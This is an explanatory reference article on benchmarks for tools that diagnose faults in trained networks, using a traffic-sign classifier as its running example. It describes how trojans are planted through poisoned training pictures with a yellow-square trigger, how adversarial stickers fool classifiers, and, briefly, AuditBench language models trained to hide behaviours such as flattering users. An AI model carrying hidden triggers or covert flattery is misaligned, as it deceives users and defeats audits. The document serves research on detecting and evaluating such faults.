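# Benchmarks for evaluating tools that diagnose faults in trained neural networks

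## What is a fault in a trained network, and what does diagnosing it mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training procedure rather than on rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise road signs, sort medical images and answer questions in text, but some fail in ways that nobody notices until they are in use. A diagnosis tool is any method that takes a trained network, with or without data, and reports whether it has a fault, what triggers the fault or what caused it. To test whether such a tool works, researchers need networks whose faults they already know. A benchmark for diagnosis tools is a collection of these networks with a record of what is wrong with each.

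The example throughout is a traffic-sign classifier, which takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the general design. The network turns an image, represented as a list of numbers, into a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple units called neurons. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a table of weights, adds a fixed offset and passes the result through a non-linear function. Training uses pictures with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The developer then checks accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled pictures kept out of training. The baseline network in *BadNets*, which sorted US signs into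 stop, speed-limit and warning signs, averaged 90% accuracy.

### Errors, bugs and faults

Some of the remaining 10% will be scattered errors, such as a blurred photograph or a sign behind a branch, but others form a pattern. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes a classifier that frequently misreads a "Speed Limit 20" sign as "Speed Limit 70" and a "School Crossing" sign as "Cycles Crossing". The first confusion could make a car speed, while the second is fairly harmless, since both crossing signs alert the driver. Both still count as faults, because a fault is a property of a trained network that makes it fail in a repeatable way on some describable set of inputs.

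The line between the two is harder to draw than in ordinary software, where any gap between the expected and the actual output points to a bug. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a network is never guaranteed to be completely accurate, so a wrong answer does not by itself imply a fault. In *MODE*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed calling a network buggy for a given label if its accuracy on that label is lower than it would be with training data that matched the real world perfectly. One of their digit recognisers was right 88% of the time overall but only 74% of the time on the digit 5. That looks suspicious, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute the ideal accuracy, so in practice they treated any improvement as a repair. Planting faults on purpose avoids this difficulty, which is a large part of its appeal.

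The number of wrong answers a network gives does not show how many faults it has, because a single fault can produce hundreds of failures. Two test sets that provoke equally many failures may have exposed very different numbers of faults, and *CAFD* (2026) calls comparisons by failure rate highly misleading for this reason. One workaround, used in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), is to group similar failing inputs and count each group as one fault. The resulting count, which the paper describes as an estimate, assumes that inputs grouped together fail for the same reason.

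Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the definitions in the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. An error is a mistaken human action or system state, a fault is the manifestation of that error in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do its job within specified limits. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) likewise treats the fault as the root cause and the failure as the visible deviation, and adds that a fault may stay hidden for some time. For the sign classifier, the error might be a careless choice of training photographs, the fault weights that respond to the wrong part of the picture, and the failure a stop sign that the car classifies as something else.

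Bugs in the training code are different from faults in the trained network. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) uses the word "fault" for developers' mistakes such as choosing the wrong type of network, picking an unsuitable activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) or miscalculating the loss. Such a mistake can leave a fault in the weights, but correcting the code does not repair a network that has already been trained. Correct code will also produce a faulty network if the training photographs are unbalanced. An engineer cannot easily fix the weights by hand, because a misbehaviour usually involves many neurons whose individual meaning is unclear, so the usual remedy is more training.

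### Three families of fault

An adversarial fault is a failure triggered by a deliberately chosen change to the input. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built road-sign classifiers. Without tampering with the training, they searched for a change to the image, either small or confined to a few patches, that would make a classifier give a label they had chosen. They printed the result as black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. When they put the stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier they attacked gave the chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

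Gu and colleagues tampered with a network's training data by adding copies of the pictures with a small sticker on the sign, in one version a plain yellow square, and labelling the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting network misread about 90% of stop signs that carried the square. It also classified a real stop sign near their office, with a yellow Post-it note on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A behaviour that someone plants in a network and that appears only in the presence of a specific pattern is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The network's average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the baseline, so a buyer who checked only the average would have accepted it. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, so a buyer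 who checked each class might have noticed a problem without being able to tell what it was.

Eykholt and colleagues had to compute their stickers from the network as they found it, whereas someone who plants a trojan can choose the trigger. The two kinds of sticker are hard to tell apart from outside. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme on trojan detection. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that a patch which reliably causes misclassification could be either kind. A network that is simply bad at one class adds to the confusion. The researchers tried to make their test networks accurate and resistant to adversarial patterns, but false alarms were still a problem.

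A semantic fault is a failure tied to a feature or concept that a person can name, such as a background, a subgroup or a topic. If nearly all the stop signs in the training photographs stand in leafy residential streets and nearly all the speed-limit signs stand beside open highways, training can lower the loss by making the network's answer depend on trees. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that models could recognise objects fairly well from image backgrounds alone, and that changing the backgrounds lowered average performance. It also found that more accurate models tended both to exploit backgrounds more and to withstand changes of background better. A good classifier can therefore make some use of context, and this is a fault only where it makes the network fail, for example on a stop sign in front of a petrol station.

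The third family, distribution-shift faults, consists of losses of performance that occur when the data in use differ from the training data. For example, accuracy drops when the car maker switches to a camera with warmer colours and a wider lens. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of sign recognition on vehicle hardware, distinguishes signs of a familiar class in an unusual physical form from signs whose class was not among the 41 used in training. The system labelled one large blue direction board, which was unlike the training examples, with only 52% confidence, low enough that it would probably have revised the label. In another case it gave a wrong label with confidence well above the 60% at which it commits to an answer, so low confidence is not a reliable warning of a shift.

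A fault in a car's neural network does not necessarily make the car fail. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sticker attacks on four commercial vehicle models. They had no access to the manufacturers' networks, so they computed the stickers on stand-in networks. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, stand-in network and vehicle, 28 had no effect. One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work at every moment of the approach. An attack with no effect may therefore mean that the sticker did not work on the car's own network, or that the rest of the car's system compensated for the network's mistake, so it is poor evidence that the network was sound.

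### What a label should name

The families overlap. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes adversarial examples as perhaps the most extreme form of brittleness to distribution shift. The shifts that Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) study in *Dataset Interfaces* include changes in background, lighting and object attributes, the sort of features that define semantic faults. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) used an automated adversarial search to find semantic faults, namely the camera angles, lighting and weather in which an object detector or a simulated self-driving car fails.

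In the leafy streets example, accuracy stays high as long as the validation pictures come from those same streets, but the car starts to miss stop signs when it drives into a city centre. One engineer may log a distribution-shift fault while another logs reliance on the background. Both are right because they are describing different things, so a benchmark that records only one description will mark a correct report as wrong. The benchmark has to specify whether its label names the cause of the fault, the trigger (in the broad sense of whatever in the input sets it off) or the symptom that an observer sees.

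Trojans can complicate diagnosis further. Reese and colleagues planted trojans triggered by a colour change across the whole image, such as a sepia tone. In a sign classifier, such a trojan might go unnoticed until the maker fits a camera that produces warmer colours.

| Case | Cause | Trigger | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Post-it | Poisoned training pictures | Yellow square on the sign | Stop sign read as speed limit |
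| Graffiti-like stickers | Ordinary training, no tampering | Computed sticker pattern | Stop sign read as speed limit |
| Leafy streets | Lopsided choice of photographs | Background without trees | Stop signs missed in the city |
| Sepia trojan | Poisoned training pictures | Warm tint over the whole image | Wrong labels after a change of camera |

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to classify bugs by cause. It sorts them by where the defect enters, in order to test which explanation methods help with which bugs. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or labels. The paper's example is a set of photographs in which every bird appears against blue sky. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, for instance when a coding error resets some of the weights. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input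 when the model is used, such as a domain shift or a mismatch in image preprocessing.

The scheme's categories are clear, but they do not correspond to the three families. The Post-it trojan and the leafy streets both count as data contamination, although a person would look for them in quite different ways. The trojan can also change category because, as Gu and colleagues note, a malicious trainer could set the weights by hand and leave the data alone. The test-time category does not fit well with the definition of a fault as a property of the network. Under that definition, the fault is the network's dependence on the old camera's colours, and the new camera only exposes it.

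### Detecting, describing and locating

Diagnosis consists of three jobs, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Detection means determining whether a network has a fault. The TrojAI teams built 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned, to test how well detectors could identify which ones had trojans.

Description means saying what triggers the fault. *TABOR* (2019) planted a trojan in a traffic-sign classifier and ran a tool that tries to reconstruct triggers. One reconstructed pattern overlaid the real trigger but was larger, so the tool detected the trojan correctly but described it rather badly. The search also found patterns unrelated to the planted trojan. One of these covered the sign itself, and the paper attributes it to a trojan "naturally existing" in the network. This pattern counts as a false alarm if the tool is scored against a record of planted faults.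 It is debatable whether it shows a fault at all, since a person could not read a covered sign either.

Locating the cause of a fault can mean finding the part of the network responsible or finding where the fault came from. Ma and colleagues looked for the part responsible. They compared the neurons that matter for recognising a 5 correctly with those that matter when the network mistakes another digit for a 5, called the second group "faulty neurons", and used them to choose new training pictures. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Finding those neurons helps explain how the trojan works, but doesn't show that somebody slipped stickered pictures into the training set.

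How much of this a tool can attempt depends on what it can access. Black-box tools use only the network's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also use the weights or the internal activations, which are the outputs of individual neurons. A tool that looks for faulty neurons needs white-box access. So does weight analysis, a family of trojan detectors that search the weights for statistical anomalies without running the network. Hamdi and colleagues did not need white-box access, because their search used only the score that the detector or driving program earned in each simulated scene. Even white-box access may not include the training data. TrojAI assumed a buyer who has the complete network but little or no view of the data used to train it. Such a buyer may be unable to find the origin of a fault, however closely the tool analyzes the weights.

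A benchmark for diagnosis tools scores how well they examine a fixed set of faulty models. The more familiar robustness benchmark instead scores the models themselves, using a fixed set of inputs such as a thousand photographs of signs in fog.

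## What must a benchmark contain to test a diagnosis tool?

A benchmark for diagnosis tools needs nine parts: faulty models, fault-free controls, ground truth, proof that each fault is active, rules on access and compute, a fixed answer format, a scoring method, simple baselines and a hidden test set. If any of these is missing, a useless tool can score well or a useful tool can score badly.

### Faulty models, clean controls and ground truth

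A set of difficult pictures, such as signs in fog, can test a diagnosis tool only if it comes with a network known to fail on them. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare slice discovery methods, which search a dataset for slices (groups of examples that share an attribute) on which a model does clearly worse. Existing robustness datasets either marked only a few slices or lacked trained models that failed on them, so the researchers built 1,235 test cases, each consisting of a dataset, a model and a record of the slice or slices on which the model fails.

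A benchmark with only faulty models cannot measure false alarms, so a program that always answered "faulty" would get a perfect score. The benchmark also needs clean controls, which are models that closely match the faulty ones but lack the planted fault. If the builders plant a trojan by giving a downloaded network extra training and use the untouched download as the control, a detector could get a perfect score by picking up traces of retraining. Reese and colleagues report that trojans were significantly easier to detect when the networks in a test all came from a single starting model, because a tool could examine how the weights had changed from that model. A fair control therefore needs the same amount of extra training, on correctly labelled pictures.

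Ground truth is the benchmark's record of which fault each model has. Without it, a developer has to judge a tool's reports by eye, and people easily see patterns in groups that have none. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random selection of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to have a common theme.

The record of each fault should be as detailed as the answer it will be used to mark. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) compares tools that look for mistakes in how a developer set up a network. One of its labels, "ACH(2)", means a poorly chosen activation function in the third layer (index 2, counting from zero). A scorer can use a label like this to mark the kind of mistake and the layer separately.

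### Proof that the fault is active

Planting a fault does not guarantee that the network learns it. If a network trained on stickered stop signs ignores the sticker, a detector that reports no trojan is correct, but the benchmark will mark it wrong.

The usual check for a trojan is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted answer. In one TrojAI round on language models, Reese and colleagues admitted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Over the whole programme they accumulated 28,235 leftover models, more than they used. Some had missed the accuracy requirements and others were surplus.

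A semantic fault needs a different check, since there may be no trigger that switches it on and off. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a slice as a fault only if

*accuracy on the slice < accuracy on all other examples − ε*

where ε is the smallest gap that matters. They set it to 10 percentage points. A classifier that reads 92% of signs correctly in front of trees and 78% elsewhere has a gap of 14 points, so its dependence on trees would qualify.

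There is often no single correct answer to compare a language model's response with. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to show hidden behaviours such as flattering the user. They tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour, and a second language model scored the responses from 0 to 10. Every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. The comparison with the original is necessary because a chatbot may flatter people without any special training, so flattery alone would not show that the training had planted the behaviour. The check is reliable only if the second model scores the responses accurately.

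Strict entry requirements can make a benchmark too easy, because a fault that takes effect almost every time may also be easier to detect. Reese and colleagues tried existing detectors on models they had rejected for having trojans that were too weak. In a question-answering round, most detectors did almost as well as before. In the language-model round, four detectors that had separated the official trojaned and clean models perfectly did worse on the weak trojans, and the worst result was close to guessing. The language-model comparison had only 12 weak models, but it is still a good reason to publish the measured strength of each fault instead of only a pass mark, so that readers can check whether a tool missed only the weak faults. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the success rate of each of the 12 trojans planted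 in an image classifier, and these range from 30.8% to 100%.

Real-world faults need the same proof. *AIFaultBench* (2026) gathers 770 reported faults from AI software projects. These faults are in software systems, not trained networks, but the difficulty is similar. The paper reproduces 652 of them and documents why the other 118 did not reproduce. The collection took about 1,640 hours of work.

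### Access, compute and the form of the answer

Tools with access to different information do different jobs. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's answer, on pictures that already contained the trigger, so the tools only had to highlight it. Nine other tools had to construct a likeness of the trigger without any pictures that contained it, so ranking all 25 together would make no sense.

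The number of example networks that developers can learn from also matters. Reese and colleagues released 1,000 in TrojAI's first image round, but only one clean and one trojaned network in some later rounds. Those later rounds were closer to the situation of a buyer who has a single suspicious model and little to compare it with.

A benchmark needs a limit on compute, because otherwise a tool that tries every patch in every position could beat a much better method by running longer. Reese and colleagues ran each submitted detector on a virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory, one graphics processor and no internet connection. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools by giving them to an AI agent that questions the suspect model, and stopped each investigation once the agent had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

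The benchmark also has to specify the form of the answer. Otherwise, if a tool produces a blurred yellow shape, somebody has to decide whether it counts as finding a yellow square. Casper and colleagues showed people ten pictures produced by a tool and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Multiple choice makes the answers simple to mark, but the task is easier than a real investigation, where there is no list of candidates.

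### Scores for each diagnosis job

Detection tools usually give each network a suspicion score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

*true positive rate = faulty models flagged ÷ all faulty models*

*false positive rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models*

Lowering the threshold catches more faulty models and also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one:

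*AUC = (pairs in which the faulty model scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all faulty–clean pairs*

Suppose two faulty networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each faulty network with each clean one gives four pairs. The faulty network scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.

TrojAI's first main score was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Rating a clean network 0.9 likely to be trojaned scores 2.3, while rating it 0.999 scores 6.9, although both are the same mistake once a threshold turns them into a yes or no. Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for example by clipping extreme values, when their detectors were already fairly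 good at telling clean networks from trojaned ones. The programme therefore switched to AUC.

AUC includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. A company that can investigate at most one false alarm per hundred clean networks cares only about the far left of the ROC curve, where two detectors with the same AUC may differ a lot. A benchmark should therefore also report the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate.

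For a tool that describes a fault by picking out examples, a suitable score is precision at k:

*precision at k = members of the true slice among the tool's top k examples ÷ k*

Eyuboglu and colleagues use k = 10. If the planted slice is pictures of signs without trees, and seven of the ten pictures that a tool ranks highest belong to it, the score is 0.7. The same formula can score how well a tool locates a fault when the tool ranks layers, neurons or training pictures.

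Precision at k measures only the top k results, so a tool that finds just a small part of a slice can get a perfect score. It also favors tools that return many slices if only the best match counts, as in *Domino*. Suppose the true slice contains 5% of the pictures, and a tool returns 25 groups of ten pictures drawn at random. There is about a 90% chance that at least one group contains two or more members of the slice, which gives a precision of 0.2 or better. The benchmark should therefore fix the number of slices each tool returns, as well as k.

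When the answer is a description in words or a suspected cause, the natural score is success within a fixed number of guesses:

*success within g guesses = faulty models for which at least one of g guesses matches the label ÷ all faulty models*

Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, allow ten guesses and do not penalize wrong ones as long as one is right, although an engineer would have to follow up every wrong guess. Results from ten guesses are therefore not comparable with results from one, and the more guesses a benchmark allows, the less its scores reflect false leads.

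### What detection scores mean when faults are rare

A buyer whose detector has flagged a network wants to know how likely the network is to be faulty. The answer is the detector's precision, which depends on how common faults are:

*precision = (t × b) ÷ (t × b + f × (1 − b))*

Here t is the true positive rate, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all networks that are faulty.

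A detector's precision depends on the share of networks that are faulty. In a benchmark of 10,000 networks, half of them faulty, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate flags 4,500 faulty networks and 500 clean ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 faulty networks and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so its precision is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. Its AUC is the same in both cases because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

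This detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1 in 100. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A benchmark would therefore need about 3,000 clean models to rule out a rate above 0.1%. In the first twelve rounds of TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, the test sets contained between 50 and 252 clean models each. Even with no false alarms on 252 clean models, a test would only rule out a rate above about 1.2%. These test sets can show which of two detectors is better, but they are too small to show whether either is good enough to screen networks that are mostly clean.

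### How many faults are enough?

Sample size is a problem for faulty models too. Casper and colleagues had 100 people judge the output of each tool and give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a success rate p measured on n independent trials it is

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05. This estimates how much the result would vary if another 100 people saw the same pictures of the same trojan. But readers usually want to know how the tool would do on other trojans, and for that the sample size is 12 trojans.

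Suppose a tool either reveals a given trojan or does not, and its success rate is near 50%. With 12 trojans, the standard error of that rate is about 14 percentage points. Asking a thousand people about each trojan, or running the tool a thousand times, would show more reliably which of the 12 it reveals, but the sample size would still be 12.

In practice the standard error is somewhat smaller, because a tool may reveal a trojan to some people and not to others. Reese and colleagues report results on these 12 trojans for FEUD, a tool that tries to turn a reconstructed trigger into a recognisable picture. Between 3% and 92% of people recognised the trigger, depending on the trojan, and the average was 45%. The spread across trojans gives that average a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

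A benchmark gains more from adding different faults than from adding copies of the same fault. Sheshadri and colleagues run each tool 16 times on each of 56 models, which gives 896 investigations per tool. If these were independent, the standard error at a 50% success rate would be under 2 percentage points. But the 56 models share 14 behaviours, and if a tool tends to succeed or fail on a behaviour whichever model has it, the standard error could be as large as 13 points. The true standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

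A benchmark needs about 100 different faults to bring the standard error of a tool's success rate down to 5 percentage points. Comparing two tools on the same faults is easier, because some faults are hard for both, but a gap of 5 or 10 points on a dozen faults is still weak evidence that one tool is better.

### Simple baselines and a hidden test set

A benchmark must include baseline results obtained without the tool, because a score means little on its own. People who guess among eight options are right 12.5% of the time, so a result of 20% in the survey by Casper and colleagues is only modestly better than chance. They also compared the saliency tools with an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using the network. Most of the tools struggled to beat it. Without that baseline, a highlighted trigger might have looked like evidence that a tool had uncovered something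 about the network.

The baseline for an investigating agent is the same agent without the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues included such a baseline, an agent that could only chat with the suspect model, and found that some tools made the agent less successful. For trojan detection, one simple baseline would be to flag any network with unusually low accuracy on a single class, since planting the yellow-square trojan in *BadNets* lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs.

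A benchmark needs a hidden test set because developers adjust their tools until the scores improve, and some of that improvement will be specific to the models they have seen. Reese and colleagues kept their test networks on their own servers, while Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developers to tune their tools on.

The hidden test set should contain kinds of fault that are absent from the development set, not just new copies of familiar ones. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), a study of tools that diagnose mistakes in training programs, found that the evaluation setup affects measured performance. It also notes that nobody had separately measured how well these tools perform on a program whose architecture, dataset and course of training are all unfamiliar. New kinds of fault are also needed when tools give their answers in words.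 If a benchmark has 14 equally common faults and its list is public, a program that lists the same ten every time will name the right fault within ten guesses for 71% of the models without examining any of them.

### The unlisted fault

All these scores can be wrong if the benchmark's record of faults is incomplete. Suppose the builders plant a yellow-square trojan in the sign classifier, and a tool reports that the network misreads signs in snow. If the report is true, the tool has found a fault the car maker would want to know about, but the benchmark will count the report as an error.

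It is hard to say how often this happens. In most of the TrojAI rounds where Reese and colleagues looked for this effect, at least half of the teams' best detectors agreed in wrongly flagging 4% to 14% of the clean models. These models may have had natural vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses from ordinary training that some pattern can set off, much as a trigger sets off a trojan. The detectors may also have shared a flaw. In several rounds the wrongly flagged models had undergone stronger adversarial training (practice on deliberately altered inputs) than the other clean ones, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the false alarms or that the models had defects. Language models have a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, and acknowledge that an investigator may report one of those instead of the planted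 behaviour.

Builders can avoid the problem by simulating the predictions. In some test cases, *Domino* replaces the trained model with invented predictions whose errors outside the planted slice are random, so there is probably no other coherent slice to find. This makes scoring clearer, but without a network, a white-box tool has no weights to examine, and the random errors are simpler than a real model's. Simulation is therefore most useful for testing black-box slice discovery methods.

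Another remedy is to check reports afterwards. For a reported trigger, the scorer adds the pattern to new pictures and measures how often the network gives the predicted answer. For a reported slice, the scorer collects new pictures that fit the description and checks whether accuracy on them is lower by at least ε. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* similarly treats a user's description of a slice as a hypothesis to validate. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a system that looks for mistakes in benchmarks for AI agents. It measures how many of 12 defects, all confirmed by a benchmark's authors, the system finds. It leaves any additional findings for people to review, since they may also be real defects and it considers missing one more harmful than a false alarm.

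Checking a tool's findings takes time, and it cannot show what share of all the faults the tool found, because nobody knows the total. It can confirm that a fault exists, but not that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues computed patches to fool both clean and trojaned sign classifiers. The success rates were fairly similar overall, although small patches placed on the sign were highly effective only against some trojaned models.

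Matched clean controls, which are networks trained the same way but without the planted fault, help to distinguish planted faults from others. If the tool reports trouble with snow for both the trojaned network and its clean control, the trojan did not cause that report. The report could reflect a real weakness that both networks share, or the tool could report the same trouble for every network, and the control cannot show which. Networks that start from different random weights can also develop different weaknesses, so a single control may mislead and several are better.

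The remedies work best together. Matched controls matter most for detection, where the question is whether the planted fault changed the tool's verdict. Checking a tool's reports afterwards is essential for description, because a true description of an unlisted fault is useful. A benchmark should report both the share of planted faults that the tool recovered and the number of additional faults that a check confirmed. It should count only unconfirmed reports as false alarms.

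### A specification for each fault family

The table below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard, and uses the sign classifier as its example. The control for the trojan is also trained on images with the sticker, but with correct labels, so that a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising that a network was trained on such images. The test for distribution shift uses photographs of the same signs taken with both cameras, so that only the camera changes.

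| Fault family | Faulty model | Clean control | Label | Proof of activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (trojan) | Trained on stop signs with a yellow square, labelled as speed-limit signs | Same training, with the square present but all labels correct | Trigger pattern, the class it affects and the wrong answer it produces | High attack success rate on new pictures, near zero in the control | Detection: AUC, and true positive rate at a stated false positive rate. Description: success within g guesses |
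| Semantic | Trained on stop signs that nearly all stand in front of trees | Same number of pictures, with backgrounds balanced across classes | The named feature, the class it affects and a list of the test pictures in the slice | Accuracy on the slice lower by at least ε, with no such gap in the control | Picking out examples: precision at k. Naming the feature: success within g guesses |
| Distribution shift | Trained only on pictures from the old camera | Same number of pictures, drawn from both cameras | The property that changed and the classes that lose accuracy | Accuracy falls by at least ε from the old camera to the new one, but not in the control | Detection: AUC. Naming the change: success within g guesses |

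## How are adversarial faults and hidden triggers planted, and can tools detect them?

A carefully computed change to a picture can fool almost any image classifier, so a benchmark that labelled every such network "vulnerable" would have almost no clean controls. Some benchmark builders label individual pictures instead, recording whether any change up to a fixed size makes the network misread the picture. They can be sure of the answer because they planted the failure. Others plant trojans in some networks and label which networks have one.

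### Planting a counterexample

Suppose each pixel in a photograph of a stop sign may change by at most a small amount, ε. The network is robust on that photograph if it answers "stop" for every picture within those limits. A picture within the limits that gets a different answer is a counterexample. The margin measures how close the network is to a mistake:

*margin(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class*

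The network is robust on the photograph if the margin is above zero for every picture x within the limits.

There are too many such pictures to try them all. An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample, but if it finds none, the attack may have been too weak. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no counterexample exists, often by calculating a lower bound on the margin for all the allowed pictures at once. This makes it a diagnosis tool for one narrowly defined fault. Even if the method is mathematically correct, a bug in the program can produce a false proof.

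Such bugs are hard to catch without ground truth. At the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to contain counterexamples. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, they also picked a point near the edge of the allowed range and trained the network to give the wrong answer there and correct answers at the other points in the range. For the correct answers, they used adversarial training, in which an attack keeps searching for mistakes and the training corrects them.

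These aims conflict because the network has to be wrong at one point and right just beside it. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the training in two ways. They stopped raising the wrong answer's score once it was 0.01 ahead, because a bigger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. They also trained on the attacks from the latest 300 passes through the data, because correcting only the newest mistakes tended to undo earlier corrections.

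They then checked that each planted point was a counterexample and was hidden. They ran one standard attack from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, followed by a suite of other attacks, and dropped every case in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planned counterexamples, 206 remained. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was less than 0.001, while inputs were allowed to change by up to 0.5 in one network and 0.2 in the other. Such a narrow fault would hardly affect a car's camera, but it is well suited to catching false proofs.

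The benchmark exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. Two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of neighbouring values with their average. Both relied on a software library that treated all blocks as sitting exactly side by side, a bug its developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 counterexamples in three other networks, two of them vision transformers, and the cause is still unknown. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth verifier, PyRAT, reported no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

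Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence because verifiers that share a library can share its bugs. VNN-COMP settles some disagreements by majority vote, so two verifiers with the same bug can prevail over one that is right. A planted counterexample removes the need for a vote, since any verifier that reports the property as holding is known to be wrong.

However, the benchmark can only test for false proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every case has a counterexample, so a verifier that never reported a proof would make no mistakes on it. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary inputs so that developers could not assume every case was faulty, but the labels of those inputs are uncertain because the only evidence for them is that the attacks found nothing. The benchmark is still in use. *The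 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a version that adds a residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers.

### Building networks that are provably robust

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces 225 cases in which the network is robust and the evidence for this does not depend on any verifier. In most of them, the network's design allows a short mathematical proof of robustness.

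One design uses pairs of neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. The inputs to the two neurons in a pair are

*a(x) = γ + w·(x − x₀)*

*b(x) = γ − w·(x − x₀)*

where x₀ is the original picture, w is a list of weights and γ is a small positive number. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The score of the correct class is the larger output of a pair, or the smallest such value if there are several pairs, and every other class scores zero. The correct class therefore always wins. A verifier that calculates bounds for each neuron separately will find that either neuron can drop to zero, and it needs extra work to rule out that both do so at once.

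Another design starts from an ordinary network and calculates the exact size of the smallest change that alters its answer. The network is robust if ε is slightly below that size, but not if ε is slightly above it.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 robust cases. Marabou wrongly reported a network as non-robust five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such mistakes. Many of these errors came from limited numerical precision, for example when ε was 99.9% of the exact size. They are fairly minor, since a slightly larger change would have altered the network's answer.

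A separate test with ε above the exact size revealed a more serious bug in one verifier, which the paper does not name. The verifier reported networks as robust when they were not. Part of the program checked the possible wrong answers one at a time but apparently kept only the last result. If it found that a small change could make the network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and then found that no small change could make the network mistake it for a warning sign, it would report the network as robust. The developers have fixed this bug too.

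Most of the other failures were timeouts or networks that a verifier could not process. The best verifier depended on the design. PyRAT proved all 14 cases with paired neurons but only 19 of the 31 based on an exact calculation, while NeuralSAT proved 6 of the first group and 27 of the second. Both proved 33 cases across these two designs, so a combined total would not show the difference.

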